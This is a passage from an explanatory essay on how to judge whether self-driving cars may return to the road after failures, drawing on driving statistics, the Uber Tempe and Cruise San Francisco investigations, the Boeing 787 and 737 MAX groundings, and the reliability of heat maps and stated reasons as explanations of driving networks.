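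Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, used an almost identical calculation to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the confidence after *n* such miles is C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives

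*n* = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 0.0000000109, *n* is about 275 million miles. The shortcut of dividing 3 by the failure rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the minimum, because it assumes nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fatality rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

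Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million, but they do not prove the point about deaths. The calculation requires no deaths and unchanged software over the whole distance, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

Repeated failures are easier to study because they happen more often. In a hypothetical example, a fleet's cars drive into closed lanes at roadworks 10 times in 40 days, or 0.25 times a day. The company repairs the software, and the fleet then drives as much as before and passes as many roadworks. The table shows how many days it would take to support each of three claims about the repair with 95% confidence.

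| Claim | Highest rate allowed, per day | Days needed with no failure | Days needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate has fallen | 0.25 | 12 | 19 |
| The rate has at least halved | 0.125 | 24 | 38 |
| The rate has fallen at least tenfold | 0.025 | 120 | 190 |

A week without a failure would be very little evidence that the repair worked, because the fleet would have about a one in six chance of such a week even if the repair had done nothing.

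The waits of 24 and 120 days are slightly too short, because they treat the old rate as known exactly. Ten failures in 40 days are compatible with a true rate of about 0.12 to 0.46 a day. Allowing for this uncertainty lengthens the waits to 28 and 140 days. Failures may also come in clusters. Three Waymo cars entered the same freeway closure on one day in November 2026, probably because of the same weakness, so an analyst might reasonably count one event instead of three. Having fewer independent events makes the old rate less certain and the wait longer.

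The number of days needed also depends on how much the cars drive and where. If the company brings back half the fleet, or routes its cars around roadworks, 24 days without a failure provide only as much evidence as 12 or fewer days of normal operation.

### What a good average can hide

Suppose that one fault in Waymo's software caused an injury crash every ten million miles. Over 271 million miles it would cause about 27. The company's overall injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to 80%. Few people would notice, even though all 27 crashes had a single cause that engineers could perhaps have removed. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the related criticism that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual situations and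 minor incidents.

The average may also leave out the place where the vehicle failed. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after some had entered construction closures. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reported this decision alongside the company's September figures. The decision and the figures can both be right, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven too few miles. Even if the comparison had included freeways, the recent incidents would not have raised the injury rates, since Waymo said they caused no collisions or injuries. But a car may enter closed lanes many times before it hits a worker.

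Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge self-driving vehicles by consistent data over millions of miles, not by a "single viral video" or "isolated incident". This warning is fair for one-off failures but applies less well to a failure that recurs after a repair, because the recurrence is itself data about how the vehicle drives.

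The software also keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it difficult to draw definite conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. Waymo acknowledges that it pools the miles from all its releases, because smaller groups would give less statistical power. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's measure. By the 3/*n* rule, a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without any such crashes before Waymo could show, from that release's record alone, that it had a lower rate of them than human drivers.

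Miles driven on earlier releases are still some evidence about the repaired vehicle, because most of the software, the sensors and the company's methods carry over. A long good record also suggests that the company's testing catches most serious problems. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list similarly argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that analysts should ask how much driving adds to the confidence they already had, since nobody would release a vehicle without taking precautions. But a failure that testing missed weakens that confidence for similar scenes, and the pooled record can't restore it.

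Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough before releasing it, using a safety case and a set of tests with acceptance criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo does not rely on its crash statistics for this decision, but uses them afterwards to check that the process worked.

### Testing the failed scene and its variants

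Parked vehicles produce no driving data, so a company that had to show 120 days without incident before its cars could return could never meet the requirement. Supporters of judging vehicles by their driving can answer that engineers should recreate the failed scene in a simulator or on a test track, then test the repaired software on it and on many variants. Templeton gives the example of a car that another driver cuts off. Testers change the gap from one centimetre to ten, then to one metre and two metres. They also change the type of vehicle, the road and the weather, and have two vehicles cut in at once.

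Simulation can save a great deal of time. Suppose the fleet in the invented case passes 50 roadworks a day. Ten failures in 40 days is then a failure rate of ten in 2,000 passes, or 0.5%. Showing that the rate has fallen tenfold takes 6,000 passes without a failure, which is 120 days of ordinary driving. A company with enough computers might simulate those passes in an afternoon.

Engineers also need regression tests, in which they rerun scenes that the old software handled well to check that the repaired software handles them at least as well. These tests matter most when the repair involved retraining a network.

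Simulation can even provide some evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But software may fail in situations that people find easy, such as driving over a shadow, and a collection of human crashes will contain few of those.

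The 6,000 simulated passes are as good as real ones only if they resemble the roadworks that the cars will meet. Many simulators skip the sensors and give the software a list of detected objects, with some artificial errors added. That can test a planner, but it can't show whether the car would have detected the cones from its camera images. An end-to-end network needs simulated camera images, which take far more computing and, Templeton wrote in 2017, still did not match the real world. They have improved since then, but the remaining gap matters most for faults that depend on small details of light or texture. A useful check is to first run the old software in a simulated copy of the scene where it failed. If it drives through correctly, the copy lacks something that contributed to the failure.

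Tests also lose their value once developers have seen them. Templeton points out that every car should in theory have a perfect score in simulation, because its developers will fix or retrain the software until it makes no errors there. A perfect score on familiar scenes is then weak evidence of how the car will handle unfamiliar ones. Testers have to invent new scenes, keep them from the company until the test, and replace them afterwards. Even new scenes may not reveal the fault if the testers vary the wrong things, such as the spacing of the cones when the angle of the sun caused the failure.

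Track tests use real sensors and light, but they are slow, and a hundred clean runs only show that the failure rate for such runs is probably below 3%. Supervised driving on public roads is more realistic. After the November restriction, Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. When a specialist takes over, engineers have to partly guess what the car would have done. But testers can seek out the kinds of scenes that caused the failure. In the invented case, ten supervised cars that each passed 20 roadworks a day would complete the 6,000 passes in a month.

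## The case for requiring a proven cause of the failure, not an explained network

People who take the third position want the company to show what caused this failure, show that the repair removes that cause, and look for related faults before the fleet returns. The company would not have to explain the network's other decisions. Six thousand clean passes through roadworks would be good evidence that a repaired car stays out of closed lanes, but they would not show why it entered them before the repair.

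The maker of the hypothetical car that braked for a bridge's shadow would replay the scene with and without the shadow to show that the shadow caused the braking. It would then test the repaired software under the same bridge and on fresh tar, the shadows of road signs and other dark patches. Engineers would have to establish the counterfactual cause and much of the scope. They would need to explain the mechanism only if they couldn't establish the other two without it.

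Accident investigators work in much the same way, but they usually find more than one cause, and a company may be tempted to fix only the cheapest. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, accepts that another serious crash is inevitable and need not be a reason to stop developing the technology. But he expects a company to examine everything its vehicle did badly, even if someone else started the accident. He doesn't propose a test for returning to the road, but the investigations of an Uber test vehicle and a Cruise robotaxi show what one would have to cover.

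### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. That was nearly four times the distance the car needed to stop at the hardest braking its software allowed.

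The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. The software gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. The table shows how the software labelled Herzberg.

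| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
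| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the positions recorded under the old one. Detecting that something is moving across a road takes at least two positions. Right after a label change the software had only one, so it usually predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. If the label lasted a little longer, the software assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane rather than across the car's path.

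The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure the person's movement. Yet Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber had trained them to watch for this.

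The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before the impact. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The test driver could take over, but got no warning when the delay began. When it ended, the software would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Braking could no longer do that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the impact.

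Immediate braking would probably not have stopped the car from hitting Herzberg, but it would have made the impact much less severe. Suppose the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, up to its limit of 7 m/s² and with the quicker build-up of braking force that Uber allowed after the crash. By a rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes, it would have hit her at about 23 mph instead of 39.

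The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

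The test driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

### Several causes and an early return

At least four changes might therefore have prevented Herzberg's death: the software could have kept her earlier positions or braked at once, Uber could have left Volvo's system on, or the test driver could have watched the road. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of test drivers and failure to guard against their growing complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's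 insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its test drivers but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check some, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 drivers breaking its rules on phone use.

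If Uber had been required to address only the probable cause, it could have replaced one employee and left the software unchanged. A sensible version of the middle position would have to cover every contributing factor the company controls, including how it supervises its staff.

Uber's driving record had not revealed the fault. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In about 18 months before the crash, they had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but none in which they hit a pedestrian. Test drivers were supposed to take over when the software mishandled someone crossing the road, so the lack of such collisions was weak evidence that the software handled pedestrians safely.

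Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its testing a week later. The company resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, eleven months before the NTSB adopted its final report. It did not need the report to learn what had gone wrong, because it had the logs and NTSB investigators had discussed safety problems with it during the investigation.

By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency even if braking could only soften the impact. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car carried two employees. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with a September 2018 version of its software, and the simulated car began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is useful evidence that the new software would have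 handled the scene. But Uber ran the simulation itself and tested several changes together.

Uber also limited the returning cars to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres, compared with 29 metres at 45 mph. The lower speed reduced the danger from any related faults that Uber had missed.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a green light in San Francisco. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

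Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse what the car had done and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. It filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for paid robotaxi rides, but first blacked out large parts of Exponent's report (Cruise, 2024).

The woman landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when the car could have braked in time to avoid her. The car sent its braking command half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

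After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. But the software estimated the point of impact partly from the pedestrian's tracked position, which was wrong. Koopman adds that the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar. The software registered a side collision, for which the programmed response was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a suitable place to stop.

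About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her roughly 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because her body was resisting one of the wheels, and the software treated the mismatch between the wheels as a fault. Koopman says the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout.

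Exponent identified the misread collision as the root cause of the dragging and the map error as a contributing factor, and said a correct map would also have kept the car still. But it declined to name a single root cause for the incident as a whole. It also found that Cruise's software, like Uber's, had labelled the pedestrian inconsistently before the impact. This made no difference to the dragging, because after a collision the software responded to an unidentified object in the same way as to a pedestrian. Inconsistent labelling had been central to Uber's crash, so its irrelevance to the dragging is a good reason to make a company demonstrate a cause instead of inferring it from something odd in the log.

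### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer posted a message saying that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met federal and state officials later that day. In those meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of the whole incident, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The staff didn't mention the dragging, because they had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

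Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive the regulators. It interviewed Cruise's staff but not the officials, which limited its inquiry. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates the safety of driverless cars in the state, said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless vehicles, though the company could still test with safety drivers. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere.

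On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. It said an update would have kept the car stationary after the collision, and that it would install the update before its driverless service resumed. Within a month of the crash, the company had named a cause and developed a repair, but the cars stayed parked because Cruise still had to satisfy the DMV. Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that General Motors, Cruise's owner, hoped its admission of failures would help get the cars back on the road. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before any driverless service had resumed.

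The company that has to prove the cause usually also holds the logs. If it has already left out the worst part of a crash, a regulator has little reason to accept its account of the rest. A rule that requires a proven cause should therefore also require full disclosure and, preferably, a check of the data by someone outside the company. Uber gave the NTSB a large set of recordings and a playback of what the sensors registered. Exponent also saw frame-by-frame data, but it was working for Cruise and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

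### How far to look for related faults

Cruise's recall notice described the defect as an unwanted attempt to pull over after certain collisions. Koopman lists several other weaknesses that contributed to the crash or made it worse:

- While the woman was crossing the car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law tells drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down.
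- Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. But it checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path.
- The software then lost track of her, although she was a few feet away.
- The car moved off without waiting for Cruise's remote staff, who connected to it within five seconds of the impact.

A repair that only stopped the car from pulling over would leave the first three in place. Some Cruise staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

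Exponent was more forgiving. It thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, and that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the report's figures. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph and was 2.9 seconds from hitting her. Braking at 7 m/s², it could have stopped in under 5 metres, and it had more than 20 metres left.

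The choice of standard affects what a company has to repair. Late braking is one of the causes of the failure if the car should do what its sensors and brakes make possible, but it needs no repair if the car only has to match a reasonable human driver.

Exponent also reported that it found no hardware or software failure. The components apparently worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for the situation. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency. Much the same was true of Uber's software. A company that looks only for broken components could miss both causes.

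The search for related faults still needs a limit, or no vehicle would ever return. A reasonable search would cover every fault that contributed to the crash or its severity, and other situations that depend on the same piece of software or the same assumption. For Cruise, that would mean testing other collisions in which the car can't locate the person it has hit, but not examining how the car handles roundabouts.

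### What the investigators understood

| Level | Tempe | San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event record | Nearly complete, with labels, predicted paths and planned actions | Detailed, though the public version has large gaps |
| Counterfactual cause | Several identified, with simulations by Uber and Volvo | Misread collision and map error; Cruise said its update would have kept the car still |
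| Mechanism | Known for the discarded positions and the braking delay, but not for the changing labels | Known for the choice to pull over; the public report does not fully explain the lost tracking |
| Scope of the fault | Partly known: people crossing away from crosswalks, objects whose labels change, and emergencies needing very hard braking | Narrow in the recall notice, wider in Koopman's analysis |

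Neither investigation had to explain a neural network to find something worth repairing. Uber's software labelled Herzberg a vehicle one moment and a bicycle the next, and the repair didn't require knowing why. Once the software kept an object's earlier positions regardless of its label, it could calculate the object's direction even if the label kept changing.

A supporter of the strict demand could correctly reply that the changing labels were themselves a fault and might cause a different crash. The search for related faults should include them, but engineers can measure how often labels change, and in which scenes, without finding the reason inside the network.

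### Two aircraft that returned to service

Sometimes nobody can establish the root cause. On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston's airport. Nine days later, a battery failure on an All Nippon Airways 787 forced the crew to make an emergency landing in Japan. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, grounded the model in the United States, and other countries did the same.

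The FAA approved a redesigned battery system in April 2013, and airlines began flying the 787 again. The NTSB did not finish its investigation of the Boston fire until late 2014. It concluded that a short circuit inside one cell overheated that cell and then its neighbours, but could not establish what caused the short circuit.

Boeing's repair did not depend on the answer. The company put more insulation between the cells, changed the charger, and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vented smoke and gas out of the aircraft. In January 2014, a cell overheated in another Japan Airlines 787 at Tokyo's Narita airport, but the damage did not spread to the other cells.

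The 787 would have failed a strict requirement to prove the root cause, yet its return to service seems defensible. The engineers knew how the damage spread and could contain it whatever the cause. They could also test the containment by deliberately overheating a cell.

Some repairs to driving software work similarly. A car that never moves after hitting something until a person has checked around it will not drag anyone, whether the cause is a misread collision, a bad map or something nobody has thought of. Separate emergency braking, like Volvo's, and low speeds also limit the harm from unknown faults. But a driving policy can fail anywhere on the road, unlike a battery, which fails in one place and can be enclosed in a box. Stopping isn't always safe either, because a stationary car may block a fire engine or cause a crash on a freeway. Containment can therefore replace a proven cause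 only when the company can show that it works for every plausible way the failure might recur.

The Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded for much longer, although the cause of its two crashes was clearer. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond if this happened, but the aircraft kept flying with the same software. Knowing much of the cause did not prevent the second crash, because the remedy relied on pilots to cope with the fault instead of removing it.

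The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months. By then, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors, acted only once each time they indicated a problem, and could not overpower the pilots. Pilots had to train in a simulator. The review also looked beyond MCAS, and Boeing had to separate wiring that might also have caused a dangerous movement of the tail. This comes close to the middle position, with a known cause, a checked repair and a search for related faults. But the engineers had an advantage, because MCAS consisted of rules that people had written and could read.

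### Would this work for an end-to-end system?

The investigators of both car crashes had logs of the software's labels, the paths it predicted and the type of collision it registered. Exponent describes Cruise's prediction model as "end-to-end deep learning-based", but this model was one stage in a modular system, so investigators could read its predictions without looking inside it.

If a bare end-to-end system had been driving in the Tempe crash, the record would have contained the sensor data and a plan to continue at nearly 45 mph, but no list of labels changing every few tenths of a second and no point at which the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

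There might also have been no such point. Uber's software lost those positions between classification and prediction, which is the kind of loss that Elluswamy blames on modular designs. A network that works directly from several seconds of sensor data has no written rule that makes it start again when a label changes. It could still fail to brake for a woman pushing a bicycle, perhaps because its training data included few people pushing bicycles at night, and that cause would be harder to find.

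Investigators could look for the cause of the failure by experiment. They would first replay the recorded sensor data to confirm that the network failed again. They could then remove the bicycle, brighten the street or move Herzberg to a crosswalk, changing one thing at a time, and see whether the car braked. Such tests need care, because an edited scene may differ from the original in unintended ways, but they could establish a counterfactual cause without any labels.

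The scope of the fault would be harder to find in an end-to-end network. Engineers could deduce from Uber's rule that every object would lose its earlier positions when its label changed. If an experiment showed that an end-to-end network braked when the bicycle was gone, they could not deduce how it would respond to a pushchair or a shopping trolley, and would have to test each one. They also could not check the repair by reading it, as they could with Uber's changed rule.

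Other causes would be about as easy to find as before. Uber could still have switched off Volvo's braking and cut the second employee if its car had used an end-to-end network, and investigators would have discovered both decisions in the same way. The rules for what a car does after a collision may also remain separate from the network that drives it. A company with an end-to-end system could therefore meet part of the requirement by ordinary investigation and part by experiment. If it still couldn't isolate the cause, it would need containment that worked without knowing the cause before its cars could return to the road.

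Having the network output reasons for its plans could save developers some of this work, but only if those reasons describe what actually produced the plans. Suppose the log from Tempe had included the sentence "cyclist keeping to the left lane, continue". An engineer might take that as the cause and retrain the network to recognise people pushing bicycles. If something else had produced the plan, the engineer would be repairing the wrong thing.

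## Whether heat maps and stated reasons show why a network acted

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced a decision, and plausible if a person would accept it as a reason. The invented log entry for Tempe, "cyclist keeping to the left lane, continue", is plausible, but nobody could tell whether it was faithful just by reading it. The same problem affects heat maps, which colour the parts of a camera image that supposedly influenced a decision.

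### Why driving networks are hard to explain

A network's decision depends on combinations of inputs. Suppose a car stays out of a closed lane because of cones and a warning sign, either of which would have been enough. If an engineer removes only the cones or only the sign from the recording, the car still stays out, so her tests seem to show that neither mattered. If the network had needed both, removing either would have changed the decision, and it would make little sense to ask what share of the decision was due to the cones. A driving network combines millions of pixel values in ways like these.

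The numbers inside the network often don't match any concept people have a name for. One might rise for dark edges, wet asphalt and the backs of certain lorries, which people would not group together. Decisions also build up over time. Uber's software misjudged Elaine Herzberg for more than five seconds before the car hit her, and a heat map of the last frame would have left out most of that.

Training adds a further difficulty, because imitation learning rewards a network for matching the expert driver whatever cue it uses. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined cars. The first car's network sees the road and a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. The second sees the same image with the dashboard covered. In the recordings of the expert, the lamp predicts braking very well, so the first network learns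 to brake when the lamp is on. On the road, the lamp comes on only after the car has braked, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. The second network has to rely on seeing the pedestrian and drives well. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as the common cause, since it makes the expert brake, which turns on the lamp.

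De Haan and his co-authors tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, they printed a number on the screen showing the player's previous action. Experts often repeat an action from one frame to the next, so a network can predict their moves fairly well by copying the number. Networks that saw the number either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as those that didn't, or never played as well. In Pong, the network with the number predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than the other network, but played worse.

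De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by other researchers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's driving better than one that did not. When the two networks drove, the one given past positions averaged 6.5 collisions and the other 3.4, though the results varied widely. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) discusses a related "inertia problem" in networks that imitate drivers. In recordings, a stopped car is usually still stopped a moment later, so a network may learn to keep the car stopped because it is already stopped.

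A network can therefore do well on recorded driving while relying on the wrong cue. A faithful heat map would help reveal this because it would highlight the lamp instead of the pedestrian.

### How a heat map gives each pixel a score

One simple kind of heat map uses gradients. An engineer feeds an image into the network and picks one output, such as the braking score *S*. An algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how much *S* would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change, ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ for pixel *i*, is the pixel's score. The engineer usually ignores the sign, colours high scores red and lays the result over the image. The heat map is a post-hoc explanation because a method added to the finished network computes it after the decision.

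A gradient-based heat map can miss a cause strong enough to push a score to its maximum. In an invented example, a braking score equals 2*x*, where *x* is the darkness of one patch of road, until it reaches its maximum of 1 at *x* = 0.5. At *x* = 0.8, making the patch slightly lighter or darker doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the heat map leaves the patch blank, even though the patch produced the whole score.

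A method called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a neutral "baseline" image *b* and changing it gradually into the real image *x*. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*S*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0, the baseline, to 1, the real image. In the example, the baseline is light road with a darkness of 0. As the patch darkens to 0.8, the gradient is 2 for the first five-eighths of the way and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1.25. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1, the full braking score.

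The result depends on the baseline. Engineers often use a black image, but then *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ is zero for any black pixel, so that pixel scores zero regardless of its effect on the network's output. The heat map could then fail to show a very dark shadow that made the car brake.

Attention maps work differently, because the weights they display are part of the network's own calculation. The network gives each region of the image a raw score *s*ᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

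*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Three regions with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies the information it has extracted from each region by that region's weight before it calculates the steering. A region with a weight near zero can barely affect the steering, but a high weight doesn't guarantee that a region affects it, because later layers may not use that region's information.

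### Masking what the map highlights

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to predict steering from a front camera, using three datasets with about 16 hours of driving. The network divided each image into 200 regions and gave each one an attention weight. Adding attention did not make the steering noticeably less accurate. On one dataset, the average error was between 2.4 and 2.6 degrees with attention and about 2.5 degrees without it.

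Kim and Canny then grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. Blacking out the blob made no real difference for 62% of the blobs in one dataset and 58% in another. The researchers called these blobs spurious and removed them from the map. They had expected some spurious blobs, because attention has to pick out anything that might matter before the rest of the network processes it. For instance, it may select bushes in places where road signs often stand.

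An engineer who trusted the original map would have been wrong about more than half of the highlighted areas. The filtered map is better evidence because it rests on an experiment, but removing one blob at a time can miss causes that would each be enough alone, like the cones and the sign. The network may also react to the black patch itself, since such patches are unusual on a road. Kim and Canny studied only steering and left out frames in which the car was almost stationary, so their result does little to explain why a network brakes or fails to brake.

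*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) adds that a heat map may not satisfy the engineers who develop the steering system. Even a faithful map shows where the important pixels are but not what made them important. For the car that braked at a bridge, it would highlight a strip of road. The engineers would still have to find out whether the network had responded to the strip's darkness, sharp edge or shape.

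### Randomising the network

A heat map can look right for a reason unrelated to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem in networks that classify images. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely.

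Maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, barely changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the pixel scores soon bore no relation to the original ones, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

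In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the answers, but some of their heat maps still looked sensible and highlighted the object. An engineer who judged the maps by eye might have accepted them.

Lane markings, kerbs, vehicles and people all have strong outlines, so a method that mostly traces edges will highlight the things a careful driver looks at, even if the network is steering by something else.

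*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, finding that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. When the researchers put several objects in each image and trained the network to label only one of them, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map would look like. This partly defends guided backpropagation, but it also means that a method that works on one network may not work on another, so engineers would have to run such checks on the network that failed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of Adebayo's tests to object detectors, which are closer to what a car uses.

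Passing is only a minimum requirement, because it shows that a map depends on what the network learned but not that the highlighted pixels caused the decision.

### Systems that give their reasons in words

A written reason can state what a heat map leaves open, for example that the car is slowing because a pedestrian is about to cross. Researchers usually check these reasons against ones people have written for the same scenes. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that chooses among four actions and 21 reasons. The network scores higher for getting both right, and 33 pairings of action and reason are accepted, such as "stop" with "traffic light".

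This scoring measures how plausible a stated reason is. A network could get full marks for giving "traffic light" as its reason when it had stopped because the car in front stopped. The network in this design also calculates the probability of each action first, then passes those probabilities to the part that picks the reasons. The stated reason therefore can't have produced the action, though both may draw on the same features of the image.

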